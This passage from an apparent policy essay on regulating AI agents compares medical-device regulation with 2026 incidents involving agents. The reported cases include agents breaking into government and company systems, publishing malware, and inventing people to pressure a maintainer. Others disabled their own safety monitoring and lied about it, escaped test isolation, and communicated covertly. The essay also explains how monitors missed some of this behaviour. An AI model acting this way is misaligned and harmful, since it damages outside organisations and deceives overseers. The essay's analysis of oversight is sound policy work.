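Rogers offers two explanations for the surprising fall in serious adverse events. The first is that manufacturers had more to fear from lawsuits. Makers of Class II devices could often defend themselves in court by showing that they had complied with FDA rules, but they lost that defence when a device moved to Class I. Safety improved mainly at large firms, which fits this explanation, because small firms can escape large damages through bankruptcy. The second is that review before sale adds little once engineers know how a type of device fails. Rogers warns that relaxing the rules earlier, while people are still discovering the failures, can increase risk.

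The study also helps to distinguish products that regulation delays from products it prevents. The economist Alex Tabarrok suggests, according to the Times of San Diego, that companies had devices ready and were waiting for lighter rules. Some of Rogers's evidence fits this, since patent filings jumped in the year of the announcement when manufacturers had themselves petitioned for a lower class. But his main estimates exclude those petitions and still show a large rise, so lighter rules probably prompted new inventions as well.

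### The cost of going first

Uncertainty also adds costs. Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first company to seek approval for a new kind of high-risk device waited 7.2 months, or 34%, longer than those that followed, which implies about 28 months for the pioneer and 21 for a follower. By a rough calculation, the delay added at least 7% to the total cost of bringing the device to market. Small firms were less likely to go first, perhaps because they had less money to survive a long wait.

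Stern also found that a technology's novelty had little effect on how long approval took, while publishing objective guidelines shortened approval considerably. If the same holds for AI, a vague duty of "proportionate" supervision would delay the first applicants most, and a regulator could reduce that delay without lowering the standard by publishing what it accepts. Utah publishes its agreements, so Nolla could study what Doctronic had promised before signing its own. Companies in the EU lack that kind of guidance because the technical standards are late.

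### From devices to autonomous agents

Rogers measured the effect of easier approval before sale. Most of the cost of supervising an agent comes after sale, for as long as the agent runs, so his figures do not show how much innovation a supervision condition would prevent. They are more relevant to rules, such as Aguirre's upper tiers, that require a regulator to approve a safety case before release.

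Class III also let a company sell its device if it had good enough evidence. A ban on a comparable low-risk product would presumably reduce innovation more than Class III did, because no evidence would be enough to allow a sale.

The FDA also chose devices that already looked safe, and most AI agents are not yet mature in Rogers's sense. Developers change them often, and companies are still discovering how the agents fail. The study therefore supports relaxing the rules for a narrow use with a long record, such as routine prescription renewals, much more than it supports light rules for new general-purpose agents. An earlier brief by Rogers estimated that heavy rules on other Class II devices might prevent benefits of up to $55 billion a year, but that estimate should not be applied to AI.

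### Safer designs and public trust

Supporters of restrictions can answer that redirecting invention is often the purpose. If companies cannot sell autonomous products, they will have their engineers build tools that help professionals, and those may be safer. Utah's pilots show that rules can shape design. Nolla's AI cannot invent a treatment, and it must block or refer patients who are pregnant or have severe acne. The state says that any future proposal for new prescriptions must include similar fixed limits. But these limits are conditions on autonomous products, so they show that a supervision condition can redirect design too.

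The device evidence does not support the argument for redirection. If strict rules had merely pushed inventors towards similar devices, relaxing the rules should have drawn inventors back and reduced innovation in those devices. Rogers found no such effect. He also found that more patents mentioned safety after devices moved from Class II to Class I, probably because the threat of lawsuits was greater. This evidence comes from mature devices in a country where patients readily sue, so it does not rule out useful redirection elsewhere.

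There is better evidence that regulation can support adoption by building trust. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2015) compared medical devices in the United States with those in Europe, where companies needed less testing before sale. Testing raised costs and delayed products, but it also told buyers which products worked. According to a later summary of their research, risk would severely inhibit use without this information. Grennan and Town estimate that more testing before sale could have raised the total benefit to European patients and producers by 20%. The figure comes from an economic model of high-risk cardiovascular devices, for which trust probably matters more than for tubing or contact lenses.

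Utah may show the same effect. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two of the state's big health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the experiment. They might have been more reluctant without the state's safeguards, but their decision doesn't show how much the safeguards mattered.

Trust is a good argument for requiring evidence before people rely on a system, but a weaker one for restricting autonomy itself, because a ban stops companies from gathering that evidence in ordinary use. Grennan and Town estimate that closer monitoring of devices after approval could raise total benefits by 24%, slightly more than Europe would gain from extra testing. A trial like the Swedish one in mammography can show doctors and patients what an AI system does well, but researchers can run it only where the law allows supervised use.

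## Would either rule have prevented the AI agent incidents of 2026?

During 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems and weakened safety monitoring at OpenAI. Both rules can be tested against four incidents. Three of them happened during training or safety tests, before the public could use the agents in that form.

### Four incidents

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model broke into a Medicare statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, a government agency, and took internal files and login details. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, reports that the model had been asked to find how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in Victoria. It broke in when it could not find the figure. The model was an internal test version without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI's models also reached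 systems at three other Australian agencies that month. The company said they took no records about individual patients or crimes.

OpenAI discovered the intrusion in mid-August, about eight weeks after it happened, while reviewing old training runs. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, by emailing a public inbox. The company had wanted to finish its investigation first, but now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

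Anthropic found four cases in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during security tests. This section treats them as one incident because they had the same cause. The models were asked to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The evaluators told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work without human input. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used a leaked login to enter a security company's database. Another model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and deleted some of its records.

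McKerchar points out in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed its own breach in July. Anthropic's first search found three cases. The fourth dated from January and came to light in August.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. It also switched off the developers' misuse filters to see what the models could do. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security challenge in July. In ten of them, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July the institute's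 general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

The remaining incident involved OpenAI agents that, in two cases, treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the cause might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

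OpenAI had already seen an agent choose the more convenient of two instructions. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company told to post its results only on an internal messaging service. The rules of the public benchmark the model was working on called for entrants to post theirs on a public site. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, then followed the benchmark's rules.

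The three incidents that reached outside systems differed most in how long they went unnoticed.

| Incident | What the agent was allowed to do | Supervision during the run | How people found out | Time until discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Look up a spending figure | None that caught the intrusion | Review of old runs after a different breach | About 8 weeks |
| Claude tests | Attack a fictional target, supposedly offline | No human input for 10 to 34 hours | Search of old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure | About 7 months for the January case |
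| AISI test | Solve a security challenge with internet access | General security monitoring only | Alert about data leaving a system | Up to 3 days |

### What an autonomy restriction would have changed

A law banning unapproved action by agents would have prevented the three break-ins if it had covered research and everyone had obeyed it, but it would also have prevented the tests. AISI lets agents act alone because it wants to discover dangerous behaviour before the public can use the models, and having a person approve every step would change the behaviour it is trying to measure. A legislator would probably exempt safety testing for that reason, and the Claude and AISI incidents could then have happened anyway.

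Suppose instead that the law had applied to tests and the evaluators had hired people to approve each step. In the Claude tests, the assignment was to attack the target, which the evaluators believed was fictional. A reviewer who believed the same would have had good reason to approve the attack. Approval could have helped only if the reviewer had independently checked whether the connection was open.

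A reviewer would have had an easier task in the Medicare case, because looking up a statistic does not require breaking into a government server. But the reviewer would still have had to notice the harmful step among many ordinary ones, and people get worse at this as they review more requests.

The AISI incident includes one good example of human approval. The software maintainer had a single proposed change to judge, knew the project well and could refuse. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. This supports requiring a person's approval before an agent changes something many others rely on, but not before every action it takes.

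The weakened monitoring calls for a similarly narrow rule, that no agent may alter its own supervision. Requiring approval for everything else an agent does would add little protection, and a busy engineer might approve a monitoring change along with the rest.

### What a supervision condition would have changed

AISI's account suggests that its supervision was not proportionate to the risk. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and it says it did not reconsider the risks of open internet access quickly enough as models improved. A supervisor watching the runs might have stopped them on 25 July instead of three days later.

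Anthropic has tested whether better monitoring would have caught the Claude models' behaviour in these incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably detected the behaviour. The AI check in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents. A newer set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning after a run, missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had reasoned at length that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this.

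These results are encouraging, but Anthropic already knew what had happened when it ran the tests, so detection looks easier than it would have been in advance. The reasoning monitor's failure also shows the risk of relying on a supervisor that gets most of its information from the agent. A monitor that checked the network connection directly could have found the error in the Claude tests without interpreting anything the model wrote.

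OpenAI's breach in July shows that alerts alone do not prevent an incident. Its agents escaped an isolated security test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw agents gaining forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents communicating through an improvised message board, but the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team repaired the damage without understanding the wider problem, and the tests resumed. OpenAI stopped them only after an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion.

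OpenAI monitored its agents, so it would have passed an inspection that checked only for monitoring. A stronger supervision rule would have required the company to decide in advance which warnings must halt a test, and to practise the response. A drill that began with signs of forbidden internet access could have revealed that the people who received an alert did not know what colleagues had seen a month earlier.

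A general duty of "proportionate" supervision might have changed nothing. AISI says that giving agents internet access and switching off the filters was common practice in such tests, so a regulator who judged a laboratory against its peers in June would probably have approved the arrangements. The duty would have worked only if the regulator had demanded specific evidence, such as proof that a supposedly offline test had no internet access.

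### What an outcome rule would have changed

Under an outcome rule, OpenAI could not defend itself by arguing that nobody had told the model to enter the Medicare portal.

The criminal law is less clear, because offences of unauthorised access usually depend on what a person knew or intended. Australian experts called for OpenAI to be prosecuted. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. A law written for agents could remove this uncertainty by making the developer or operator responsible for an agent's intrusion regardless of what they knew or intended.

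Compensation alone would have given OpenAI only a weak reason to prevent the Medicare breach, because Albanese called its direct effects minor. AISI found no real-world harm from its incident. Weakening a monitor also injures nobody by itself, so a rule that required harm would not have applied. These incidents matter mainly because the same behaviour could do far more harm in another system or with a more capable agent. A fixed fine for every intrusion would reflect that danger better than compensation based on the loss.

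Any such penalty also depends on someone discovering the incident. Services Australia learned of the intrusion from OpenAI, and Anthropic had to search its own records to find its incidents. A rule that punished only known intrusions could discourage companies from making such searches.

The Australian government plans a regulator that could fine AI companies that do not "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents or that refuse independent checks of their models. A duty to notify within days of discovery would have shortened the delay of nearly four weeks between OpenAI's discovery and its email, but not the previous eight weeks, when the company did not know. To address that earlier period, the law would also have to require monitoring or regular reviews, which would make it partly a supervision condition.

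### Rules that start when a product goes on sale

Many product rules take effect when a company sells a system or puts it into use. In the Medicare case and the Claude tests, the harmful conduct happened during internal training or evaluation. AISI was neither selling a product nor using one to deliver a service. Even a strict, perfectly enforced rule on deployment might not have applied to any of these cases.

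The gap covers the period when an agent may have the fewest safeguards. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that models in development may not have completed their safety training. Testers may also switch off filters and set nearly impossible tasks to find a model's limits. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198.

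The AI Act, as first adopted, exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but a laboratory that left a connection open by mistake could argue that it never intended such a test. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act goes further by requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use, but it sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The known effects of the Medicare breach were far below that.

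OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* made a similar distinction. A model with "High" capability needed sufficient safeguards before deployment. Only models that reached the "Critical" level also needed them during development, whether or not OpenAI planned to release them.

A rule that takes effect only when an agent is sold would start too late. Suppose a company tests a new version of the invoice agent on old invoices, and an engineer accidentally connects it to the real bank account. The agent would then make real payments before the company had deployed it. A better rule would apply whenever an agent can affect people outside the test, and would require the company to verify any claim that an agent can't do so. The evaluators in the Claude tests believed the environment was sealed, so a duty that depended on their belief would not have applied.

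Aguirre's scheme would cover more of this period, because it requires official approval of a safety and security plan before anyone trains a system in its third tier. Australia's proposed "failure to prevent" offence could also cover internal models, since it would apply to companies responsible for developing them. Neither would necessarily cover an outside tester such as AISI, which controlled internet access and monitoring in its own test. The organisation that runs a test therefore needs its own duties, and the developer should tell it what the model might do once the filters are off.

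### OpenAI's containment measures

OpenAI has since changed how it trains and tests its most capable models, and frontier training now runs without live internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The company has also built a central system that tracks research jobs and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*.

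Cutting off a model's internet access limits the scope of its actions without changing its autonomy. The model can still work for hours without approval, but it has no permitted route to a Medicare portal. Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the tests had been as isolated as intended. Isolation can work even when nobody understands what the agent is doing, but someone still has to check that it holds. The Hugging Face breach, for example, began in environments that OpenAI had meant to isolate.

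The central halt is supervision, because it lets people or monitoring software stop an agent. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026) explains that monitoring models examine an agent's reasoning and actions, and can raise an alert or pause the job, depending on the risk. If the central system receives an order to stop a job, it refuses that job's next request to run the model. This can take up to 35 seconds, because the system stores permissions briefly instead of checking them again each time. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

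The 35 seconds start only after the decision to intervene. In the AISI incident, harmful behaviour continued for up to three days before the alert, and staff then stopped it in less than an hour, so a faster halt would have saved less than an hour. It would not have helped in the Medicare breach, because nobody knew about the intrusion until long after it happened.

OpenAI announced another change in August that may matter more than the speed of the halt. Staff must stop a process if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. On 27 June, the staff on call let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, staff must justify continuing, which resembles Aguirre's reversed burden of proof applied to a single alert.

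The central system also stops model output if it fails or if someone tampers with it, so an agent that disabled it would stop itself. This defends well against part of the problem OpenAI described in October. But an agent that weakened the monitors could still prevent the order to stop from being sent, so OpenAI has to protect them as carefully as the switch.

Limits on an agent's scope reduce the harm it can do before a supervisor stops it. An invoice agent that settles 400 payments a minute would make about 233 during a 35-second delay. If all of them went to a fraudster, the company could lose almost €1.2 million with a limit of €5,000 per payment, but less than €12,000 with a limit of €50. Neither scope limits nor supervision can undo what an agent has already done. Halting Mythos 5 after it had published its malicious software would not have removed the software from the 15 systems that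 installed it.

Isolation also has a drawback, because an agent trained offline cannot practise on the live web, which customers want agents to use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* puts containment first during research, and testing and close monitoring first once staff begin using a model. That order makes sense, because safety depends more on supervision as an agent gains access to real systems. OpenAI's earlier experience with a long-running model offers some evidence that supervision can work. After the model evaded its controls, the company suspended internal use and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and the company judged those they missed to be low in severity.

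### How representative the incidents are

Disclosed incidents are a selected sample because they come from organisations that kept records, searched them and published what they found. A laboratory that did none of this would appear to have a perfect record. Fortune (2026) reported on another group of OpenAI agents that had used a German wiki to communicate and tried to continue after moderators began deleting their pages. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI viewed the site. Researchers took this as evidence that employees had probably known about the activity, which OpenAI had apparently not disclosed.

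The disclosures cluster between July and October partly because one company's announcement prompted others to look for similar incidents. Anthropic's January case shows that such behaviour was happening earlier, so the cluster does not prove that agents became more dangerous in the summer.

Nobody has published an industry-wide count of comparable agent runs that ended without incident, and the partial counts differ widely. At AISI, ten runs went wrong, or about one in 12. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of them, in 43 attempts (21%). Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among roughly 141,000, or about one in 23,500. But every AISI run had internet access, while Anthropic counted runs in which it thought a model could have obtained it. Anthropic later searched some 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. Most of those agents probably had no way to reach an outside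 system, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of what they would have done if they had.

These rates also don't apply to ordinary use, where agents normally have their filters on and nobody has told them to attack anything. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The incidents show that capable agents can do this when supervision is weak and their access is wide, but a legislator cannot use them to estimate how many invoice agents will misbehave.

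Outside investigators can correct some of the bias. METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, and Redwood Research published their own report on OpenAI's July breach. An agreement with Anthropic also gives METR access to transcripts and employees for at least eight weeks. In an August letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, American lawmakers asked OpenAI to release its logs and a detailed timeline. A regulator could go further by requiring every laboratory to report how many runs had access to live systems, how long they lasted and how many went wrong. Like mileage for robotaxis, those figures would let people compare the failure rates of different laboratories and methods of supervision.
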